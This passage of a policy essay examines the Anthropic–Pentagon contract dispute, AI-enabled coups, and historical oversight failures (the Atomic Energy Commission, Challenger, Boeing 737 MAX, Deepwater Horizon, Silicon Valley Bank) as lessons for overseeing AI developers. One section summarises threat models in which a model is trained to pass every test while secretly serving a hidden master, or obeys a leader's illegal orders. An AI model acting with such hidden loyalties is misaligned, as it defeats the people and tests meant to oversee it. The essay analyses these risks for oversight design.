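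The argument about surveillance is different because it is mostly about values, on which an AI company has no special standing. But a practice can be lawful only because Congress has not yet considered it. American agencies can buy some location records from data brokers without a warrant. Human analysts could never read all of them, but an AI model could combine them with other records to build a profile of nearly everyone. Elected officials have not clearly decided to allow this. Anthropic's refusal left Congress free to decide, but the company would have a much weaker case for refusing if a law settled the matter.

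Both sides could have protected their main interests by parting ways. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this argument to the appeals court, saying the government needn't buy the model if it doesn't suit its needs. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules seem able to deal with unwanted subcontractors. The majority replied that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of how each contractor used Claude. That may justify a ban on Claude in military systems, but not a boycott of the company's unrelated business.

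Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement will have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. An officer who can't support a policy can at least ask to retire quietly. If a company can't decline a contract term without officially becoming a security risk, it has little of a supplier's freedom and, without having taken an oath, part of a soldier's duty to obey.

### When the person giving orders breaks the law

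"All lawful uses" is a fair condition if someone reliably stops the unlawful ones. Officers usually ask military lawyers whether an order is legal. Rosa Brooks, a Georgetown law professor who has worked at the Pentagon (not the scholar Risa Brooks), reports in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025) that Trump dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force soon after returning to office. Courts can rule against the government, but often only after it has acted. Civilian control works badly when elected officials set out to break the law.

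Soldiers have sometimes stopped an illegal seizure of power by refusing to take part. In April 1961, French generals took over Algiers to prevent Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops over the radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some officers stalled or refused to remove the lawmakers, who met and voted to end martial law the same night. The court that later removed Yoon from office partly credited the soldiers' reluctance.

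Refusal works when a ruler can't find enough people willing to comply, so a single refusal may achieve nothing. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese authorities imprisoned him, and his army went in under other commanders.

AI could make those people unnecessary. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out how in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse. Systems that could do these jobs better than people would remove that dependence, and the authors describe three ways in which a small group might take advantage:

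- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president could insist that military robots obey him as commander in chief. If their developers trained them to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone could train a system to pass every test and then act for a hidden master. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a company's chief executive could arrange this without any employee knowing.
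- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

The paper was about systems well beyond those of early 2025. Models have since become much better at hacking, but no army has replaced most of its soldiers with machines, so the loss of soldiers' refusal as a check on coups is still a forecast. But the argument doesn't require full automation. If a coup that once needed ten thousand willing soldiers needed only five hundred, the plotters could choose them much more carefully.

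Rosa Brooks argues that the usual way of studying civil-military relations misses threats of this kind because it assumes that the armed forces are the main body able to coerce a whole country. She points to cyberattacks, engineered viruses, AI-made disinformation and very rich individuals as other sources of such power. Her domestic example is the Department of Government Efficiency, the small team that Trump put under Musk in 2025. It took control of federal payroll, personnel and data systems, and within weeks it had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen billions of dollars. Many agencies that had resisted Trump in his first term complied quickly. Meanwhile, Trump was firing generals and admirals who displeased him. Brooks is not reassured that civilians were "most assuredly controlling the military".

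Her examples vary in how much they depend on new technology. The team under Musk had computer experts and AI tools, but it got into the systems because the president let it in. It is therefore a better example of a civilian leader using his authority in a new way than of a rival to the state. The case still counts against any theory that measures a democracy's health by whether the experts obey. A developer that gave officials whatever they asked for would do well on that measure, even if the officials wanted help watching their opponents.

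### Can a company take the soldier's place?

If machines take over work that people might have refused to do, someone may need to build refusal into the machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to prohibit help with coups in both their models' instructions and their government contracts. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance is a modest version of such a contract rule, since surveillance would help a government find and stop its opponents.

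One company is a weak substitute for soldiers, though. Like Xu, it can be replaced. Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. A company also knows less than a soldier, who usually refuses a particular act that he can see is wrong. Anthropic can't see what the military does with Claude, so it had to rule out whole categories of use in advance, some of them lawful, and would not have known if the Pentagon had ignored the limits.

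Relying on the company also gives one chief executive a decision that thousands of soldiers used to share. Forethought considers leaders of AI companies the people most likely to plant secret loyalties. A company that can train a model to refuse an illegal order can also train it to obey the company. The Pentagon's fear of hidden tampering is therefore reasonable in general, though the Pentagon had no evidence against Anthropic.

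An open refusal to sell is still worth protecting. It does the country little harm while there are other suppliers, and it lets Congress and the public learn what the government wants to do. After Anthropic refused, Americans could argue about AI surveillance before it happened. A refusal that a company hides, or delays until the middle of an operation, has neither advantage and should be illegal.

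Congress could apply to military AI the rule that already applies to soldiers. The models would presume that orders are lawful but refuse patently illegal ones, such as an order to fire on a legislature. Legislators would write the rule, and testers who answered to Congress as well as the president would check that the models followed it. Companies would then be carrying out a public decision instead of making their own. But copies of one model will tend to make the same judgement, whereas soldiers each make their own. If the model's judgement is wrong, the whole force may obey an illegal order or stop in the middle of a legal defense. That is a good reason to buy military AI from several developers, as Forethought recommends, and to keep enough people in the chain of command that a ruler still has to persuade some of them.

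## What happened when the state ran the technical programme itself?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it owns Claude. If the government owned the models and employed the engineers, no company could decline to sell and no investors would expect a profit, which is one reason some people want to nationalise AI development. The United States has run dangerous technical work before, in its civilian nuclear agency, the space shuttle programme and the Navy's reactor programme. Officials in each directed people who understood the work far better than they did, and the results differed greatly among the three.

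### The Atomic Energy Commission

In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, Harry Truman's administration backed a War Department bill that would have kept atomic energy largely under military control. Truman privately withdrew his support the next month because the bill left him little power to remove the people in charge. In 1946 Congress passed a different bill, which gave control of the whole field, including weapons, to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a body of five civilians.

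Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to watch over the AEC. *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Davis, 2004) describes the committee's unusual powers. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and later had to give it advance notice of certain decisions so that Congress could block them. It employed about 20 people when most committees could have no more than ten. It is the obvious precedent for the joint committee on AI that Senator Van Hollen wants.

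Hardly anyone in Congress outside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could see what the AEC was doing. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only when he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. Other members of Congress had to take the committee's word for most things, and few knew enough about the subject to argue.

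The committee's members also wanted what the AEC wanted. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought its essence was a "positive sense of mission" to develop atomic energy. Its members preferred to settle policy with the AEC in private, before anything reached the floor of Congress, so they were not well placed to criticize decisions they had helped make. Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 that neither side was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC.

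In 1954 Congress gave the AEC conflicting duties. Fearing that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in nuclear power, it opened the technology to private companies. It told the AEC to encourage the new industry and protect the public from it, while continuing to build weapons. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that one agency could not do all three. They wrote it for the AEC's successor as regulator, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh on the AEC.

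Within two years, a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison asked to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence. The commissioners then voted three to one to issue the permit, on condition that the group resolve the safety questions before running the reactor. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

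The Joint Committee was furious, and in 1957 it got Congress to require the AEC to publish such reports and hold public hearings on reactor applications. But it did not want to slow the programme down. In 1956 two of its members had proposed making the AEC build six reactors of different designs as fast as possible. The committee's staff considered splitting the AEC in two but advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. That worry was reasonable in a new field and would also be reasonable for AI.

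The dispute that did most to discredit the AEC was about emergency cooling. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel will melt unless an emergency system quickly pumps in more. Experts trusted the thick buildings around the small early reactors to contain the damage. By the late 1960s power companies were ordering much larger reactors, and in 1967 an AEC task force found that a melted core might get through the building. The public's safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested properly.

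The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho for this purpose, but it kept diverting money from safety research to a new type of reactor it was eager to develop. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho finally ran some small tests on an electrically heated model core that was nine inches long, compared with 12 feet for a real one. About 90% of the emergency water flowed straight out of the break without reaching the core. The tests showed that the AEC's methods for predicting what would happen were unreliable, though they didn't prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

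The AEC tried to settle the matter quietly and kept the test results even from the Joint Committee. News of the tests could have delayed licenses for new plants and reduced support for the AEC's new reactor. In June 1971 the AEC published interim safety rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of outside critics, attacked the rules, and some scientists in the AEC's laboratories shared the group's doubts. The public hearings that followed took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

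The final rule made only small, though important, changes to the interim one. Walker and Wellock also credit the AEC's regulatory staff with imposing high standards over the industry's protests. The staff were badly overworked, because their caseload grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970 while their numbers grew by half. So the AEC was probably better at safety than its critics believed, but it had given people good reason to distrust it by hiding bad news to protect a technology it was promoting.

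By 1974 both sides of the nuclear debate had reasons to split the agency. Critics wanted a regulator that didn't also promote nuclear power, and Richard Nixon wanted one that would license plants faster during the energy crisis. Gerald Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the two new agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the rest. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, soon after the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster" for the industry.

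The new regulator had less reason to hide bad news, but that didn't make it good at finding it. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson.

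The US government may be repeating the AEC's arrangement on a small scale. The Commerce Department's AI testing center has both "Innovation" and "Standards" in its name, and its officials report informally to a White House that wants American developers to win.

### The loss of Challenger

NASA owned the space shuttle and decided when to launch it, but private companies built most of it. Officials wanted a spacecraft that would fly often and cheaply. In 1973 NASA chose Thiokol to build the shuttle's two booster rockets, largely because of its price, even though NASA's evaluators had ranked it last of four bidders on design and development.

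Each booster came in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the joint open, though Thiokol had expected it to close. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered, but some NASA engineers disagreed. Leon Ray, at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, recommended a redesign that October. He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, and the first warned of "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, found no reply to either memo.

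Neither NASA nor its contractor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. No one reported the damage at NASA's top-level review before the next flight. NASA officially counted the second ring in each joint as a backup, although it acknowledged in its own paperwork that the ring might not work once the rocket built up pressure. In December 1982, NASA's Marshall center stopped counting it as a backup. NASA then waived its requirement for a backup and kept flying the shuttle.

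On the night of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger the next morning because the forecast was well below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Managers at Marshall challenged them, and Thiokol's executives overruled their own engineers. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. According to the Rogers Commission, the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems or the engineers' objections, and would probably have called it off if they had.

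In the discussion that night, people compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings, and since some of those had been warm, cold didn't look especially important. The commission later added the undamaged flights and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. NASA and Thiokol already had these figures, but nobody had compared them.

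A run of 24 safe flights was also much less reassuring than it seemed. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38% chance (0.96^24) of completing all 24 safely.

Was anyone shirking? *Power to Explore*, an official history of the Marshall center, reports that the commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but failed to tell senior officials. Many people took this to mean that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule.

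The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that story in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found a disastrous mistake but no misconduct. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she wrote (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She called what happened the normalization of deviance, in which people inside an organization gradually come to accept departures from their own standards. Each time the engineers found damage, they analyzed it, made a change and concluded that it was safe to fly again. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. The original design had allowed no damage, but after several flights new damage looked normal because people were comparing it with old damage.

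This is hard to explain with a theory based on incentives, such as Feaver's. The people working on the joint thought they were following NASA's procedures, so they were not weighing the chance of being punished for disobedience. Feaver could still call the result shirking, because his definition includes incompetence, but the threat of punishment would not have corrected an error that nobody recognized. It might even have made engineers less willing to record the damage.

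Incentives probably mattered earlier, though. Redesigning the joint would have taken time and money, and an agency under less pressure to fly might have decided sooner that it was necessary. Vaughan's account also explains the later flights more convincingly than it explains why Ray's memos went unanswered. Ray, a NASA engineer, warned of catastrophe in plain terms in 1978, before there were any successful flights to make the risk seem normal.

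NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint and set up a safety office at headquarters. In 2003 it lost Columbia and another seven astronauts, after insulating foam damaged the shuttle's wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it released several models with the same fault, saw no harm result, and stopped thinking of it as a fault.

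### Rickover's reactors

The US Navy wanted submarines that could stay underwater for weeks, which meant putting a nuclear reactor next to the crew. Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, ran the programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so if one turned him down he could try again as an official of the other. His first submarine, Nautilus, went to sea under nuclear power in 1955. Davis cites the view that the Joint Committee saved the project from hostile admirals.

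Private companies did much of the work here too. Westinghouse and General Electric ran the laboratories that designed the reactors, and private shipyards built many of the submarines. But Rickover would not let a contractor be the judge of its own work. His headquarters, Naval Reactors, hired young engineers and trained them until they could check a contractor's calculations and reject a bad design. He stationed representatives at the laboratories and shipyards to watch the work every day and report directly to him. He read copies of his staff's draft letters, so he often heard about a problem before anyone had decided to tell him. He also interviewed every officer who applied to run a reactor, and examiners regularly tested the crews at sea.

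This was police-patrol monitoring by people who could recognize a violation. Naval Reactors also did more than NASA to draw out dissent, and the board that investigated the loss of Columbia held it up as an example. Managers at Naval Reactors insisted on hearing minority opinions and were expected to look for objections themselves if nobody disagreed with a proposal, so somebody there would probably have had to answer Ray's memos. By 2003 the programme had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident.

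The Navy says that it has never had a reactor accident. That is an impressive record over seven decades, though secrecy forces outsiders to rely heavily on the Navy's word. Two nuclear submarines sank, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, killing 228 men. The Navy doesn't blame the reactor in either case, but Thresher's reactor probably shut down after a leak, leaving the crew without the power to drive the submarine to the surface. Rickover's office later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

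Rickover had the expertise to judge the work, people on site to see it, and the authority to stop it. That explains the record better than public ownership does, because the Soviet state owned its submarines too. In 1961 a reactor on one of them, K-19, lost its cooling, and eight of the crew died of radiation poisoning within weeks.

Rickover used the same advantages against his own superiors. In the early 1950s the Navy twice passed him over for promotion to admiral, which would normally have ended his career. Senators objected, and the Navy promoted him in 1953. He reached retirement age in the 1960s, but successive administrations kept him on, usually for two years at a time. When Symington joined the Joint Committee, he was shocked by Rickover's "unbelievable influence" there.

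That influence went well beyond safety. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the Navy in the early 1970s, wanted some cheaper ships without reactors so that he could afford more ships. Rickover lobbied Congress for nuclear ships, and in 1974 Congress required nuclear power for the Navy's main warships unless the president decided otherwise. It dropped the requirement four years later. Rickover was supposed to be Zumwalt's subordinate, but he had found a second principal in Congress that preferred his advice, much as Avant's theory of divided principals would predict.

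John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's Navy secretary, finally persuaded the president not to reappoint Rickover, who left in January 1982, just after his 82nd birthday. Three years later the Navy censured him for accepting about $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines he oversaw. He had escaped the scrutiny he applied to contractors and crews. Reagan kept the office and its powers but gave future directors a term of eight years, and Congress put the arrangement into law in 1984. A fixed term is a sensible compromise because it gives a director time to learn the job and resist pressure, while letting officials choose someone else without a fight.

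### What public ownership changed

Public ownership gave officials powers they don't have over AI developers. Congress could break up the Atomic Energy Commission with an ordinary law, and NASA could ground its shuttles without going to court or being sued by shareholders. No supplier could insist on its own conditions for using nuclear weapons, the way Anthropic did with Claude.

Running the programme itself did not ensure that the state's experts reported bad news. The AEC withheld the cooling tests from the committee it was legally required to inform, and at NASA, reports of the damaged O-rings went no further than the Marshall Space Flight Center. Neither agency had profits to protect, but both had budgets and schedules, and the AEC also had a favorite project. These can create much the same incentive to hide problems. A government can also classify its failures as official secrets, which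 a company cannot do.

State ownership also left an expertise gap. Even where Naval Reactors closed the gap between the government and its contractors, one remained between Rickover and the politicians he answered to. A president could understand what a nuclear submarine was for, but he could hardly tell whether Rickover's safety standards were necessary or whether another engineer could maintain them, so firing him was risky.

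The parts of Rickover's system that worked best were his skilled headquarters, his representatives on site and his insistence on hearing objections. He used all three with Westinghouse and General Electric, so none of them requires the state to own the company. But the Navy was the only American customer for submarine reactors, and a contractor that shut his people out would have lost the business. OpenAI and Anthropic have plenty of other customers, so Congress would probably have to pass a law to put government engineers inside those companies on similar terms.

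## What happened when regulators relied on the firms they oversaw?

Rickover put his own engineers inside the companies that built his reactors. Most regulators can't do that, so they rely on the firms they oversee for information and sometimes for inspectors. Official inquiries have examined how this reliance went wrong at Boeing, on an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico and at a California bank.

To correct a problem, an overseer has to see it, judge how serious it is and then act. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) saw too little of what Boeing was doing. The agency that regulated offshore drilling lacked the skill to judge the work and had a stake in letting it go ahead. The bank's examiners found serious weaknesses but didn't get them fixed in time.

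### Boeing's employees as the FAA's inspectors

The FAA must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but it authorizes Boeing's employees to do much of the checking and to decide on its behalf whether a design meets federal rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reports that Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people and the FAA office supervising it had 45. Only 24 of those 45 were engineers, and some knew little about key technical parts of the plane.

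In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, an update of a 1967 design. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, but in March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let MCAS move the tail further. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

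The international reviewers found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But Boeing had spread the details across many documents and briefed separate groups of officials, so it was hard for anyone there to see what the system could do. Boeing didn't update its certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds, and its summary of the hazards arrived too late to influence the design. The FAA had at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then handed them to Boeing's unit. The reviewers believed that if the FAA had stayed involved, it would probably have obtained a safer design.

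Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also investigated, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing approved a more powerful version of MCAS and, within hours, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

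Boeing's design assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it by 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. In ten seconds it could move it more than twice as far. The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance for test flights, and the international reviewers found no studies to support it.

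At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result, but the House staff found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2016 one such employee raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

These employees worked on behalf of both the FAA and Boeing, but only Boeing paid them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Under Boeing's procedures, they were also supposed to try to settle problems inside the company before going to the FAA's experts.

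Boeing had a large financial reason to make MCAS sound unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed with this plan.

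On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought it, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the plane's previous flight, when a third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out how to cut the power to the tail control. The captain of that flight did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. On March 10, 2019, another faulty reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

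Tougher penalties for breaking the rules might not have helped, because Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations, which the House staff took as evidence that the regulations were flawed. Even with better information, the FAA might not have acted, since the staff found cases in which its managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing.

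Questioning Boeing's senior managers might not have helped either. The chief project engineer told the House staff that when he approved the redesign, he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken so long to respond.

### The agency that collected the oil money

On April 20, 2010, an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP under 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. It killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico.

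The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, oversaw offshore safety, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and issued drilling permits. A 1978 law required it to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil while protecting people and the environment. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed, found that demand for revenue and pressure from the industry often pushed the agency toward development. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's view that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict, but MMS also brought in money that politicians wanted.

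Under several administrations, MMS tried to make companies adopt a documented system for managing safety, including their contractors' work. The industry objected, and MMS did not issue the rule until September 2010, five months after the explosion. It also proposed to collect more data on accidents, but dropped the idea when the White House budget office agreed with companies that it would cost too much. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate. The commission inferred that American companies left many injuries unreported.

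MMS inspectors often knew too little to judge what they saw on the rigs they visited. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarized by the Society of Environmental Journalists, found that inspectors started the job with little or no experience of deepwater drilling. They carried checklists and were responsible for more than 3,500 platforms and rigs. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of the technology, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). The industry was also handing more work to specialized contractors, but MMS had not changed its oversight to make them more accountable.

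The commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses played a role in the blowout, though various bodies had found that some MMS offices broke ethics rules. *Noteworthy Macondo finding that has received little attention* (offshoreenergy, 2011) describes the chief counsel's conclusion as overlooked by the public. Even honest inspectors lacked training and worked for an agency that wanted the drilling to continue.

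A better regulator might not have prevented this blowout. The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two of its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. An inspector might not have been on the rig when the companies made them. But a regulator that collected reports of near misses would have had a better chance of noticing that the industry was becoming careless.

The commission recommended an approach that still relies on oil companies, the "safety case" that regulators use in the North Sea. The company has to identify the dangers of a specific operation and show the regulator how it will manage them, so the burden of proof is on the company. The safety frameworks that AI developers publish are somewhat similar, but developers don't need an American regulator to accept one before they release a model. Regulators also have to be able to tell when a safety case is wrong,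 so the commission wanted the Interior Department to develop its own experts in assessing risk.

### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology startups and had invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, worried customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. It was then the second-biggest bank failure in US history, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*.

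The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank and had already identified many of its problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices of weaknesses a bank needs to fix. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that this was about three times as many as its peers had. *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures* adds that the Federal Reserve began preparing an enforcement action in August 2022 but hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed.

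The Federal Reserve's own review (2023) put Silicon Valley Bank's board and managers first among the causes of its collapse, because they had failed to manage its risks. It also found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and did not do enough about the weaknesses they found. Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote that supervision had lacked "sufficient force and urgency".

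In Feaver's terms, detection was likely but punishment was not. A bank that has 31 open findings and no penalty has little reason to worry about another one.

The review partly blamed a 2018 law that had loosened the rules for banks of this size, and a less assertive style of supervision under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. These conclusions deserve some caution, since the Federal Reserve was judging itself and Barr was judging a policy he had inherited. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog found the conclusions about the change in supervision the most interesting in the review but also the vaguest. According to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review conceded that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank.

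American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* argues that the review should have put more blame on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate increases. Those increases reduced the value of the bank's bonds. But they affected every American bank that held long-term bonds, and nearly all of those banks survived, so the increases can't fully explain why this one failed.

Judgement was a problem as well as speed. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) later recommended guidance telling supervisors to consider a bank's future risks as well as its financial indicators. Supervisors are likely to hesitate to penalise a profitable bank when the danger depends on future interest rates.

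### Seeing, judging and acting

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Deepwater Horizon | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the overseer see? | Poorly. The FAA had scattered information, and Boeing employees acting for it did not pass on what they knew | In part. MMS could inspect rigs, but companies did not have to report near misses | Yes. Examiners had made 31 findings that were still open |
| Could it judge? | In part. It had few engineers for the work, and some lacked experience | Poorly. Inspectors had little training in deepwater drilling | Mostly, but supervisors underestimated the danger |
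| Would it act? | Doubtful. Managers sometimes overruled specialists who objected to Boeing's designs | Reluctantly. MMS also had to promote drilling and collect revenue | Too slowly. An enforcement action was unfinished after seven months |

All three overseers had more than one weakness, but it still helps to know which was worst. In a hypothetical case, an overseer has a 90% chance of seeing a serious problem, a 90% chance of judging it correctly and a 20% chance of then acting in time. It would correct the problem only 16% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2). Perfect inspections would raise this to 18%, while tripling the chance of acting in time would raise it to 49%. In practice, the three chances affect one another, because officials who doubt their own judgement are slower to act.

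### What disasters can't teach

Governments appoint commissions to study disasters, but rarely to study the years in which nothing went wrong. As a result, a feature of oversight that was also present in those years can look like the cause of a disaster. Before Challenger's launch, engineers made a similar mistake by comparing only the flights with O-ring damage.

For example, 39% of the Boeing employees surveyed perceived undue pressure, but the House staff's summary gives no figure for other manufacturers, or for Boeing when it was developing planes that proved safe. If the figure was usually about 39%, pressure alone can't explain why the MAX crashed. The 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank are better evidence because we can compare them with the roughly ten findings at each of its peers. But most of those peers survived, so a supervisor who treated every finding as an emergency would have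 been wrong most of the time.

Aviation also provides the best evidence that relying on firms can work. Airline accident rates fell for decades while the FAA was delegating certification work to manufacturers. By 2019, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and accidents on US airlines had killed one passenger in more than ten years. Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work. The reviewers thought even extensive delegation did not in itself make flying less safe, as long as the regulator stayed involved.

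Airlines could hardly have become so safe if delegation routinely hid deadly flaws. But this record doesn't prove that delegation made flying safer. Engines, cockpit warnings and pilot training all improved over the same period, and accident rates might have fallen faster with more government engineers. Aviation also has independent investigators who study each serious accident and publish what they find, so manufacturers and regulators can correct mistakes that certification missed. AI has no equivalent yet, so delegation is riskier there.

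Disasters also create pressure to act before anyone knows what went wrong. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS on May 19, 2010, according to the OCS Safety Oversight Board. Three days later, while oil was still pouring into the Gulf, Obama announced the commission that would investigate the spill. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* links the breakup to public and political attitudes at the time. The commission later called the new structure a significant improvement, but thought it still left safety officials too exposed to pressure for more production and revenue.

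### What to check in AI oversight

The Boeing case suggests checking whether bad news can reach officials outside the company. An auditor or safety tester at an AI developer should be able to call officials directly and be required to report a serious test result even if it breaks no rule. Officials also need to know when a developer changes a model after they have assessed it, because a safety report on an earlier version could mislead them as the FAA's knowledge of the original MCAS did.

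The Deepwater Horizon case is a reason to check what an overseer gains when the industry it oversees grows. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, for instance, could give franker advice if its testers did not answer to officials whose job is to promote American AI. A government that buys a developer's models has a similar conflict, so the office that judges a model's safety should be separate from the office that needs the model. Oversight should also cover the contractors that run developers' tests.

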